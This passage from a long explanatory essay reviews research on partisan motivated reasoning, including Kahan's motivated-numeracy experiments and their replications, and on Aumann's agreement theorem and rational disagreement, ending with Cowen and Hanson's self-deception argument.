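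That is a probability of 30%. But if reliable sources were right only 60% of the time, the same ten answers would lower her trust from 80% to about 77%. Accurate sources would be hard to recognise, and her original bias would last much longer even if she had no motive to protect it.

*Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* reports two experiments in which 735 people judged political headlines, saw a fact-check and judged the headlines again. They updated their beliefs about the headlines in a nearly Bayesian way, though less so when the content was politically charged. Their trust in the sources was more resistant to change, particularly when the sources had party labels or the fact-check went against their politics. A person may therefore accept that her favourite newspaper got one story wrong and still trust it almost as much as before. That might be motivated, or it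 might be sensible if she has read the paper for twenty years and doubts the fact-checker.

### Voters as advocates

Williams thinks that experiments alone won't settle the question, because an inventive enough critic can nearly always explain the results without motives. He argues that we should also judge theories by how much they explain and how well they fit what we already know. His own theory starts from the claims that people who support a party want it to gain power and status, and that people who have to argue for something tend to start believing it. If both are true, party loyalty should turn people into what he calls "partisan press secretaries", who look for ways to justify their side without realising it.

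The theory explains why partisans often believe things that upset them. People who believed whatever made them feel good would not exaggerate the dangers the country faces, but an advocate might, if her party promises to deal with them. The theory also explains why partisans give way to strong evidence, since a press secretary who denies obvious facts persuades nobody. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans in one study came to agree on the number of American casualties and on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction. They still disagreed about whether the casualties were high and why nobody had found the weapons.

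Observational equivalence is a problem for this last example too. A voter who already trusted George W. Bush could honestly think it more likely that Iraq had hidden or moved the weapons than that Bush had lied about them. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) gives such an account, in which people trust members of their own party because they infer that those members are more likely to be right. If Maria thinks her party has been right about ten issues, she has a reason to listen to it about an eleventh.

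Williams replies that such accounts don't explain why people would trust obviously slanted sources, or why sports fans and warring nations show the same biases as political parties. The comparison with sports fans is the stronger argument, because fans of both teams can watch the same match and still disagree about the referee. The argument about slanted sources overlooks that each side may sincerely think only the other side's media are slanted. Williams also admits that his theory doesn't fit easily with evidence that partisans sometimes avoid hearing their opponents' views, since a good advocate should want to know what the other side will say.

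In Little and Nunnari's experiments, having to argue biased people, which supports one of Williams's two claims. But learning where their party's politicians stood didn't seem to turn them into advocates, which raises doubts about how far his other claim extends. Williams could answer that his theory is mainly about people highly engaged in politics, and that few people feel much need to defend their party's position on ranked-choice voting in another state.

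### Why the results differ

The task people are given seems to matter. Little and Nunnari used some of the same propositions and the same main questions in both experiments, and found an order effect only when people had to argue. But participants in the studies by Thaler and by Hubeny and colleagues were biased even though they only had to judge claims. Those claims reflected directly on their own side. A rise in murders makes Obama look bad, and Nobel Prizes make Spain look good, but it is not obvious that Democrats look better if ranked-choice voting is a good idea.

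People in those two studies also had little else to rely on. Thaler designed the messages to contain no useful information, and few Americans know how many Nobel Prizes Greece has won. In that situation, a slight preference can decide an answer. The same preference may have too little influence for researchers to detect when people have real arguments, endorsements from politicians they trust, or repeated feedback.

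Small stakes may encourage bias. In Thaler's scoring system, someone who thinks a message has a 50% chance of being true but says 55% loses an average of a quarter of a point out of 100. Payments for accuracy made no difference in the feedback experiments, but they were far smaller than the stakes in a decision like choosing a job. Caplan pointed out that a voter usually has even less to lose by being wrong about politics.

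Someone who joined a team a few minutes ago can't have learned different facts from it, but she also hasn't gained friends, enemies or a reputation to protect. The bias on Team Spain could therefore be much weaker than real partisan bias, or little more than a willingness to play along. Members of real parties do have friends, enemies and reputations at stake, but they also have different information, so it is harder to tell whether motives cause their bias.

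Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment* and conclude that both motives and ordinary beliefs contribute to partisan bias. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still count how to identify motivated reasoning among the field's basic unsolved problems. The newer experiments make it hard to maintain that motives play no part. They also suggest that motives add a fairly small bias to each calm judgement, and that much of what looks like stubbornness comes from what people already believe and whom they trust.

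The bias is clearest when people are arguing or feel hostile. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may be more biased than ordinary voters because they spend so much time defending a position. They didn't test any politicians, though. People who argue for a living may have learned to allow for the bias, but experience only partly protected competitive debaters from it.

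## Do knowledge and reasoning skill make people more biased?

Practice at arguing only partly protects people from bias, and reasoning skill may not protect them. If people who reason well use that skill to defend their own side, teaching everyone more science and statistics won't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, and might even push them further apart.

Surveys seem to support the worry that knowledge and reasoning skill make people more biased. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, list American studies in which partisans with more education, scientific knowledge or skill with numbers disagreed more than other partisans. The topics include climate change, fracking, evolution and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003.

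But this correlation doesn't show that able people handle evidence worse, because they may have seen more of it. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both start out 50% sure that fracking is dangerous. Each article in the Democrat's newspaper multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each article in the Republican's newspaper divides his by 1.5. After one article each, she is at 60% and he is at 40%. After five, her odds are 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, which puts her at 88% and him at 12%. Keen readers end up much further apart than casual readers, even though both groups give each article the same weight. People with strong opinions may also learn more about politics because they care about it, in which case the disagreement came before the knowledge.

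A separate claim is that skill makes people more biased in how they handle a given piece of evidence. To test this claim, researchers have to give the same evidence to people with different levels of skill.

### Skin cream and gun control

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his co-authors ran the best-known test. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues showed people the results of a made-up experiment on a new skin cream:

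| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

It is tempting to conclude that the cream works, because 223 is much more than 75. But that comparison ignores the people who didn't use the cream, and many of them got better too. It is also tempting to compare 223 with 107, but more than twice as many people used the cream as didn't. The right comparison is between the shares who got better:

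With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) ≈ 75%

Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) ≈ 84%

People who used the cream were therefore less likely to get better. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* points out that comparing fractions takes more time and effort than comparing whole numbers, which people practise constantly. Kahan and his co-authors chose the numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

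Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about gun control. It compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't, and showed how many in each group had more crime a year later and how many had less. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so the right answer was that the ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other. Each person saw only one table.

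The 1,111 American adults who took part also answered nine questions that measured their numeracy, meaning their ability and readiness to reason with numbers. 59% of participants misread the table. Among the most numerate people, who got at least seven of the nine questions right, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% did so for the gun-control table. Political views affected how people read the gun-control table but made no meaningful difference to how they read the skin-cream table.

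The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how this bias varied with numeracy. Partisans who answered three numeracy questions correctly were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun-control table correctly when the right answer suited their side. For those who answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points.

Numeracy helped mainly when the right answer was welcome. Highly numerate conservative Republicans were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to see that a ban had increased crime, but only 3 points more likely to see that it had reduced crime. Highly numerate liberal Democrats were 32 points more likely than less numerate ones to see that the ban had reduced crime, but only 11 points more likely to see that it had increased crime. The 3-point and 11-point differences could be due to chance.

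Kahan and colleagues think people start with a shortcut and stop there if they like the answer. If they dislike it, those with the necessary skill look harder and discover that the shortcut was wrong. This selective use of skill is called motivated numeracy. In the original study, the partisan gap was 20 points larger among numerate people, but the margin of error was 16 points, so the true increase could have been as small as 4.

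### What is identity-protective cognition protecting?

Kahan and his co-authors attribute the result to identity-protective cognition, which they describe as a kind of psychological self-defence. Some factual beliefs become signs of group membership. Like Caplan's voters, someone who is wrong about climate change loses almost nothing by it, but if she disagrees with her friends, she may lose their trust or even her job.

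They think few facts become badges of this kind. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and on such topics better reasoning should lead to more accurate beliefs. But when a fact becomes a badge, people who reason well have as much reason as anyone to agree with their group, and they are better at finding arguments for the group's view. The researchers call this rational for each person but potentially disastrous for a democracy. They conclude that better science teaching, though valuable, won't end such conflicts unless people also stop treating the disputed facts as signs of loyalty.

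The theory explains why skill might increase bias, but the experiment didn't test the social part of it, because participants answered online, where their friends couldn't see what they said. Participants may have carried over a habit from situations where friends do find out, or relied on what they already believed about guns. The researchers were surprised that a person with average political views was 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban had increased crime. They suggest that many people of all political views expected such a ban to fail, which would mean that ordinary expectations also affected the answers.

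### Has anyone repeated the result?

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found partisan bias but no sign that it was stronger in numerate people. In an email reproduced on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (*Failure of failure to replicate*, 2018), Kahan objected that it was misleading to call this a failed replication, because the study had a smaller sample that varied less in numeracy and ideology. The objection is strong, since the study had only 55 participants. Kahan and Ellen Peters also reported finding the effect again in their own sample of 1,596 people.

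In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) used a table about whether stricter entry rules made immigrants more or less radical. They say in their summary that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", but they mean only that people's politics biased their answers, and this bias was no stronger among numerate people. They had planned to recruit 1,600 people but could afford only 746, most of them British. Their numeracy test was also rather easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it was poor at separating very skilled people from fairly skilled ones. They list an Australian study of 504 people, about climate change, among the successful replications.

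Researchers disagree about how to classify the results of *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, by an overlapping team, describes them as a failure to find the pattern, but others have called them mixed. The COVID-19 study found no partisan bias among 1,114 Americans who read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, so even the basic bias doesn't appear on every controversial topic.

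The best test so far is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023). They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers had confirmed was representative enough of the American population. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the numbers from the original experiment.

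People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their political side. But numeracy improved their accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their side. On gun control alone, the pattern was the opposite of Kahan's, with a bias of 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people. But only about a fifth of the participants saw the gun control table, and the difference could have been due to chance.

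This study deserves more weight than the earlier ones because it was large, independent and representative, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. If its results are right, teaching people to reason with numbers would help both sides read data more accurately, but the gap between them would stay about the same.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) reported similar results in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*. They asked British people to judge from a table whether Muslim prayer rooms had increased or reduced support for extremism in German towns. In two experiments, with 974 and 1,004 people, participants tended to do better when the correct answer suited their ideology. Highly numerate people's accuracy fell from 89% on the skin-cream table to 68% on the prayer-room table in the first experiment, and from 85% to 75% in the second. Less numerate people did about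 equally badly on both tables.

So skilled people seem to have used less of their skill on the political question. Kahan's theory predicts that they would do this mainly when the answer was unwelcome, but the researchers found no sign of that. Their test included only the 323 people in the first experiment whose ideology was far from average, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### Are reflective people closer to the Bayesian answer?

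Kahan had found a similar pattern with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to question an answer that comes to mind easily. For example, many people say that a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now first, but the runner is second. American participants took the test and then heard either that people who accept climate change do better on it or that sceptics do. They tended to think the test was more valid when they heard that their own side did better, and this tendency was strongest among those with the highest scores.

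Tappin and colleagues object that prior beliefs could explain this result too. Someone who is confident that climate change is real has an honest reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics score higher. People who think more carefully may be better at noticing that such a result conflicts with what they already believe. A person can also criticise a study and still be persuaded by it. In a 1987 experiment, women who drank a lot of coffee were especially critical of research linking coffee to a disease, but they also became considerably more worried about getting it.

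Tappin and his co-authors therefore measured how much people changed their beliefs. In their first study, 501 Americans judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each judgment, they saw the word "true" or "false", knowing that this signal was right two times out of three. They later judged the statements again. A Bayesian who starts at 60% and sees "true" would move to 75%.

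On average, people who did better on the reflection test came closer to the Bayesian answer. The correlation was modest for error measured in percentage points, and too weak to rule out chance for error measured as a ratio.

Reflective people came close to the Bayesian answer after both welcome and unwelcome signals. Less reflective people changed their minds too little after welcome signals and too much after unwelcome ones. This is mostly why reflective people responded more to welcome signals and less to unwelcome ones than other people did. Without a Bayesian benchmark, the researchers might have mistaken that difference for greater bias among reflective people.

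These results are good evidence that reflective people don't generally update in a more partisan way. They are weaker evidence about political argument, because the single word "true" gives a clever person no reasoning to criticize. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, people who knew more about politics were more biased in judging arguments. They could think of more objections, but they also had more existing beliefs that an argument could contradict.

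In the 2024 study *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, people judged two made-up studies. More numerate people judged them more evenly, but the evidence was inconclusive about whether numeracy changed how far people favoured their own attitudes.

### Does motivated numeracy need a motive?

In their 2024 paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Levi Spectre reconstruct the process that Kahan thinks produces the numeracy effect and argue that it need not involve any goal besides finding the truth. People might check an answer more carefully because it surprises them, whether or not they dislike it.

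A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose everyone first takes the shortcut and gets the wrong answer. People then double-check 80% of the answers that surprise them and 20% of the answers they expected. When skilled people double-check, they find the right answer 90% of the time, while unskilled people find it 40% of the time. The shortcut's answer is surprising when the right answer fits what a person already believes, so the shares who end up with the right answer are:

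| | Right answer fits their beliefs | Right answer conflicts with their beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Unskilled | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% |

The gap is 54 points for skilled people and 24 points for unskilled people, even though both groups double-check equally often. The calculation would be the same if people checked surprising answers because they disliked them, so this is another case where two explanations predict the same result.

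Gustafsson and colleagues reply that the question is about what the table shows, not what is true of the world, so letting prior beliefs decide the answer is irrational. That is correct, but people can still sensibly use prior beliefs to decide which answers to check. For example, an accountant who rechecks a total because it is surprisingly large is not deceiving herself.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prior beliefs from that of political identity. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer fitted their prior beliefs about the issue. Allowing for that, they were 8 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political side. The second effect is some evidence of a motive, though a short survey can't measure everything a person believes. But neither effect was larger among numerate people, so the results count against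 both Kahan's account of the process and Glüer and Spectre's innocent version of it.

Some of the partisan gap may also be expressive responding, in which people give the answer that favors their side even though they know it is wrong. In 2018 Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood gave people similar tables about gun laws and paid some of them for correct answers, which narrowed the gap. Expressive responding could contribute to the numeracy effect because only people who can work out an unwelcome answer can hide it.

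Clearer evidence seems to reduce the bias. In their second experiment, Gustafsson and his co-authors showed people the prayer-room table again, this time with percentages next to the numbers. Among people with strongly authoritarian and traditional views, the share who correctly saw that prayer rooms had reduced support for extremism rose from 31% to 62%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone had seen the problem before and no comparison group saw it again without percentages. In the first experiment, a paragraph explaining the whole calculation reduced the bias only slightly, perhaps because many people didn't read it carefully.

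## Can honest people who know each other's opinions still disagree?

Suppose that Dana and Tom reason perfectly, neither hopes for a particular answer, and each knows exactly how confident the other is about commission. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that under certain conditions they could not disagree, even though Dana has talked to customers whom Tom has never met and Tom has seen accounts that Dana hasn't.

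Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if neither person knows what evidence the other has. He published the result "with some diffidence" because the proof is so simple.

Two people have a common prior if they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. The theorem could apply to Dana and Tom if they began with the same opinion of commission and then learned different things, but it doesn't apply if they would disagree even with identical information.

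A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Dana and Tom both see the chief executive spill her coffee, and see each other watching, the spill is common knowledge between them.

### A conversation without evidence

Aumann represents a person's information by dividing the possible states of the world into groups. The person knows which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group is true.

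Say that there are four equally likely states. Anna can tell whether the true state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Ben can tell whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. They are discussing a claim that is true in states 1 and 4, and the actual state is 1. Anna therefore thinks the claim has a probability of 1/2, while Ben thinks it has a probability of 1/3. They tell each other only these numbers:

1. Anna says 1/2. Ben learns nothing, because she would have said the same in any state.
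2. Ben says 1/3. This rules out state 4, where he would have said 1.
3. Anna repeats 1/2. If the state had been 3, Ben's answer would have ruled out her only other possibility, and she would now have said 0. So Ben learns that the state is not 3.
4. Only states 1 and 2 remain for Ben, so he says 1/2 too.

Anna has changed Ben's mind by repeating herself, and neither of them has mentioned any evidence.

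They disagreed at first even though each could work out the other's opinion before anyone spoke. Anna knew that the state was 1 or 2, so she knew that Ben's number was 1/3. Ben knew that Anna's was 1/2 because it was 1/2 in every state. But Ben thought the state might be 3, in which case Anna couldn't have told whether his number was 1/3 or 1, so he didn't know that she knew his opinion. Aumann used this example to show that the theorem requires common knowledge of the opinions, which is more than each person knowing the other's.

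### Why the opinions must match

What is common knowledge depends on a shared set of states, which contains the true state and every state that Anna or Ben can't rule out. It also contains every state that either of them couldn't rule out if one of those were true, and so on until there is nothing to add. In the example, Anna can't rule out state 2, Ben can't rule out state 3, and Anna couldn't rule out state 4 if state 3 were true. The shared set therefore starts with all four states, and the conversation reduces it to {1, 2}.

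The shared set always consists of whole groups of Anna's and also of whole groups of Ben's. Suppose it has 12 equally likely states, which Anna's information divides into three groups of four and Ben's into four groups of three. If it is common knowledge that Anna's opinion is 1/2, she must hold that opinion in each of her groups, so the claim is true in two states of each group, or six in total. If it is common knowledge that Ben's opinion is 1/3, the claim is true in one state of each of his groups, or four in total. The claim can't be true in both six and four of the same 12 states, so these two opinions can't both be common knowledge.

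The same reasoning works for any numbers. If Anna gives the claim probability a in each of her groups, its probability across the whole shared set is a. If Ben gives it probability b in each of his, its probability across the same set is b, so a equals b. This holds even if some states are likelier than others, as long as Anna and Ben give each state the same probability, which is why they need a common prior.

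Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that Anna and Ben must agree even without knowing each other's exact estimates, as long as both know publicly that Anna's is at least as high as Ben's. Both estimates have the same average over the shared set, so Anna's can't be higher in some states without being lower in others, which that public knowledge rules out.

### How long would agreement take?

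One difficulty is that an opinion doesn't reveal how much evidence is behind it. Aumann imagines people who think every possible bias of a bent coin is equally likely before they toss it. Someone who tosses it once and gets heads should then give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so should someone who gets three heads in four tosses. If another person says 1/3, neither can tell how much weight that deserves, so hearing it may bring their opinions closer without making them agree.

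Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people with a common prior will eventually agree if they keep exchanging opinions and there are only finitely many possible states of the world. Whenever a listener learns something new, she rules out at least one state, so the learning must eventually stop. Their opinions are then common knowledge and must be equal. Before that, they may repeat the same conflicting opinions for any number of rounds.

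They may also reach a worse opinion than they would have by sharing their evidence. Suppose Anna sees one tossed coin, Ben sees another, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, though together they have enough evidence to know the answer. Such cases are rare because they depend on exact ties. If each coin landed heads 51% of the time, Anna would say 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails, and Ben could tell what she had seen.

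Real arguments seldom look like this, but that is weaker evidence of irrationality than it seems. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that almost any finite series of opinions could begin a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. An expert could keep giving a probability of 3/4 and a student 1/4 until the student suddenly gave in. The only exception is when one person claims to be certain, in which case the other must agree immediately.

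They chose the states and probabilities in their proof to fit each conversation, so it doesn't show that such conversations are likely. But it does mean that nobody could prove Dana and Tom irrational from the minutes of their meetings alone. A fair test requires knowing what information people started with, or looking for patterns across many conversations.

Perhaps honest people fail to agree because they run out of time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find this but found the opposite. Suppose we want no more than a 10% chance that two people still differ by more than 10 percentage points. As long as the chance is higher than that, each opinion they exchange reduces the average squared error of the latest speaker's estimate by at least:

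0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001

This average starts at no more than 1, so about 1,000 messages are enough. Getting the chance of a one-point difference below 1% might take a million. Surprisingly, these limits don't depend on how much the two people know. Each message needs only two bits, enough to choose between four signals, rather than an exact probability.

Dana and Tom will never get through a thousand rounds on one question, but they also give reasons, which can carry far more information than two bits. The calculations may be a bigger obstacle than the talking. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners, but he admits it takes too long to be practical.

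### Predicting the other person's answer

These results are hard to apply because most arguments end while both sides still have much to learn. In *Disagreement is unpredictable*, Hanson (2002) proved a result that holds at any point in a conversation, even if new information is still arriving. If two people have a common prior, neither can publicly predict whether the other's next opinion will be higher or lower than her own current one.

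Cowen and Hanson give the example of John and Mary, who see a car speeding away. John says it is six years old and Mary says it is three. In real life, Mary can usually predict that John's next guess will be above three. But if John gave her opinion the weight it deserved, his next guess would sometimes be below three, and these lower guesses would balance the higher ones on average.

The word "publicly" matters because announcing a prediction can make it false. When Anna first says 1/2, she privately knows that Ben's opinion is lower. Suppose she tells him so. In states 3 and 4 she would have expected his opinion to be higher on average, since it might have been 1. Ben can therefore work out that the state is 1 or 2, and he says 1/2 too.

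Aaronson imagines that Bob tells Alice he sees a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she sees a 90% chance. He argues that Alice should expect Bob to move to about 90%, whereas most people in her position would expect him to move to perhaps 10% or 15%. Strictly speaking, 90% is the average of Bob's replies over all the situations in which Alice would have said 90%, and she may privately know more about which situation she is in, as Anna does. Even with that qualification, the result is very different from what people expect in ordinary arguments.

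In the talk *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson (2015) concluded that rational disagreements should follow "unbiased random walks" until they end in agreement, and that hardly any disagreement in history has looked like that. Dana and Tom's doesn't either, because each has been openly predicting the other's replies for two years. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore be false for them.

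### Is common knowledge too much to ask?

Common knowledge has infinitely many levels, but Aaronson notes that people can seldom reason reliably past three or four. Dana might also have misheard Tom, or might suspect him of exaggerating. If the theorem failed at any such doubt, we could learn little about real people from it.

In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that disagreement is still limited when people are only nearly certain of each other's opinions. If both people are at least 95% sure what their two opinions are, both are at least 95% sure that they are both that sure, and so on, their opinions can't differ by more than 10 percentage points. For a confidence level of p, the limit is 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, reduced it to 1 − p, or 5 points in this example.

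Neeman also showed that the limit can't be any lower. His example works like drawing a ball from a bag that holds one red ball, nine white and one blue. Anna and Ben each judge the claim that the ball isn't blue. Anna learns only whether it is blue, and Ben learns only whether it is red. If the ball is white, Anna is certain of the claim, while Ben gives it 9/10. Anna is 90% sure that the ball is white, so she is 90% sure that Ben's opinion is 9/10. Ben is also 90% sure that the ball is white, so he is 90% sure that Anna is certain. Their opinions differ by 10 points, exactly the limit for a confidence of 90%.

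*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) extended such limits to more situations, including conversations over a noisy channel. Its results also rule out large disagreements when people are close enough to common knowledge. So a little doubt about what the other person thinks could explain Dana being at 57% and Tom at 55%, but not their 39-point gap. They would need serious doubts about each other's honesty or reasoning to be that far apart.

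### The unstated assumptions

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out four assumptions. It must be common knowledge:

- which prior the two people share;
- that each revises it by the rules of probability;
- that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it;
- that each learns only things that are true.

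Lederman shows how people can disagree if the first of these fails. In the example, Evens and Odds are discussing whether the number on a die is even. Evens knows whether it is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. Each pair contains one even number, so she always puts the probability at 1/2. Odds knows whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. When it is in {1, 2, 3}, he starts from the same prior as Evens, in which all six numbers are equally likely, so he says 1/3.

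But when the number is in the second group, Odds has a different prior, which gives 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other number 1/9. His answer is then:

(1/9 + 1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 1/3

Odds therefore says 1/3 whatever the number is, Evens always says 1/2, and both facts are common knowledge. Suppose the number is 1. They have the same prior and reason correctly, but they disagree and will never stop. Odds thinks the number might be 3. If it were, Evens would think it might be 4, in which case Odds would have the other prior. So although they share a prior, this isn't common knowledge between them. Lederman also argues that people can disagree even when it is common knowledge that they share a prior, if it isn't common knowledge which prior it is.

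The example is artificial, since Odds's second prior has to be chosen exactly for his answer to be the same in both groups. But it drops a strong assumption. Two scientists who trained together may well have similar priors, but they still can't inspect each other's. If they were nearly sure of each other's priors, presumably less disagreement would be possible, as with other kinds of doubt.

Some of Aumann's other assumptions matter less. One is that people always know when they don't know something, so they can learn even from the absence of a signal. Lederman notes that the theorem holds without this, as long as people know that they know what they know, and learn only truths. Geanakoplos (1989) worked out exactly which errors in handling information allow people to disagree.

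The most disputed assumption is the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He didn't find this conclusive, since people who respect each other may still think the other has made systematic errors. He also mentioned the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant. The theorem doesn't settle whether rational people can have different priors, or the separate question of whether people who disagree despite sharing a prior are being honest.

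### Do people converge in the laboratory?

Experimenters can give people a common prior by showing them exactly how chance determines the answer. Cowen and Hanson cite an unpublished 2004 experiment by Hanson and William Nelson as evidence that disagreement persists even in the laboratory, and that people can still publicly predict whether the other person's opinion will be above or below their own. Cowen and Hanson report no figures from the experiment, so published experiments are better evidence.

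Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, tested 48 students in groups of six. In each game, the researchers picked one of four urns at random. Each urn had two compartments, one with mostly red or mostly green balls and the other with mostly black or mostly white balls. The students bet on whether the urn came from the first pair (green-and-white and red-and-black) or the second (green-and-black and red-and-white). The payments rewarded them for betting in proportion to their real beliefs.

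Each student first saw one ball privately from the red-or-green compartment. This ball alone could not show which pair of urns was more likely, because each pair had one mostly red urn and one mostly green one. In half of the games, everyone then saw 14 balls from the black-or-white compartment. If most were black, a student who had seen a red ball should have favoured the first pair, and one who had seen a green ball should have favoured the second. Honest students therefore reached opposite conclusions from the same public evidence about as often as the theory predicted.

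After the last ball, the students saw how many bets the whole group had placed on each pair during the game, and bet once more. If they had all reasoned well and trusted each other to do so, they would now have agreed. But they still disagreed in 9 of the 24 games. In 16 of 144 cases, a student bet against the pair that had received more bets, although that pair was right in 21 of the 24 games. Practice did not reduce these cases, which rose from 2 in the first game to 5 in the second and 9 in the third.

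In their final bets, students gave their own earlier bets more than twice as much weight as other people's, though in theory all the bets were equally informative. Georg Weizsäcker found a similar-sized bias in 2010 when he pooled experiments in which people could learn from others' choices. In the urn experiment, much of the bias came from about a fifth of the students, who had strongly favoured one pair after seeing a single useless ball. These students gave their own bets more than ten times as much weight as others'. The rest gave their own bets only about 50% more weight, a difference that could have been due to chance.

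Andreoni and Mylovanov conclude that people are too sceptical of other people's reasoning. In the other half of the games, the public balls came from both compartments, which gave everyone the missing information directly, and disagreement faded. So students had trouble learning from other people, even though they could learn from the balls. Some scepticism was reasonable, because a fifth of the group had made a basic mistake, but the students who had made that mistake were the ones who ignored the others most.

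None of the students had any reason to prefer one urn to another, so wishful thinking about the answer can't explain the result. They may have flattered themselves about how well they reasoned, or just never thought about what the other bets revealed. Hales (2009), in *Are investors really willing to agree to disagree?*, found evidence for the second explanation in laboratory markets, and concluded that traders speculate against each other largely because they fail to consider what other people's actions reveal about a share's value. If someone offers to sell you a share for $50, for example, she may know something about it that you don't.

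People also seem to expect others' opinions to be hard to change. Suppose Dana thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, Tom thinks it is 30% likely, and Tom is about to consult a perfectly accurate source. Dana should expect him to end up at 100% with a probability of 0.7 and at 0% with a probability of 0.3, for an average of 70%. If the source is worthless, she should expect him to stay at 30%. The better the source, the closer she should expect his opinion to move to hers.

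Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested this with neutral and political statements. Participants expected information to bring people who disagreed with them closer to the participants' own view, even on politics. When the other person agreed with them, they correctly expected no change on average. But they expected an accurate source to bring a disagreeing person only slightly closer than a poor one would, mainly because they thought the source's reliability would have little effect on what the person concluded from a piece of news. The participants never argued with each other, so the study doesn't directly test whether people converge. It does suggest one reason why they might not try, since people who expect good evidence to achieve so little have little reason to share it.

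## Does persistent disagreement show self-deception?

Dana and Tom can't both be honest reasoners with a common prior. Cowen and Hanson think most lasting disagreements are like theirs, and that self-deception is the best explanation. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People often go on disagreeing about facts after each has learned what the other thinks.
2. Honest truth-seekers with a common prior would not do this, even if they had different information.
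3. Most people who disagree are not lying about their opinions, so their priors must differ.
4. The likeliest difference is that each person has a self-favouring prior, which is a starting assumption, not based on evidence, that one reasons better than others.
5. People condemn this assumption when they notice it in someone else.
6. By their own standards, then, their disagreements are dishonest.
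7. They don't notice this because they deceive themselves about it.

Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people "systematically violate the rationality standards that they profess" and apply to others. Dana and Tom can both believe everything they say and still be dishonest in this sense. Someone who favours herself but accepts that everyone else may do the same is not dishonest in this sense, however stubborn she is.

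Priors could differ in many other ways, but Cowen and Hanson doubt that people are born with different opinions about commission, or about most other things they will argue over. DNA couldn't store that many opinions, but it could store a general tendency to trust oneself, which would be enough to sustain disagreement. A person's mood, or the way she first hears a question phrased, can nudge her towards one answer. If she also assumes that she reasons better than other people, she will keep that answer when they disagree.

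### Two arguments against favouring yourself

Suppose Dana assumes that she reasons better than Tom, but admits that if she had been Tom, she would have assumed that Tom reasons better. Cowen and Hanson object that this is a strange way to make predictions. Dana's and Tom's experience, education and intelligence all help to predict which of them is right about commission. But once Dana has taken all such facts into account, being Dana rather than Tom gives her no further reason to favor her own view. She may still trust her own judgment more because she has spent ten years in sales, but then Tom should also trust her judgment over his own for the same reason.

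The other argument concerns where priors come from. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) imagines you learning that the only reason you are convinced fleas sing is that an experimenter altered your brain. You should presumably give up the belief. Similarly, if you are more optimistic than your sister only because you inherited a different gene, it is hard to see why you should trust your optimism over her pessimism.

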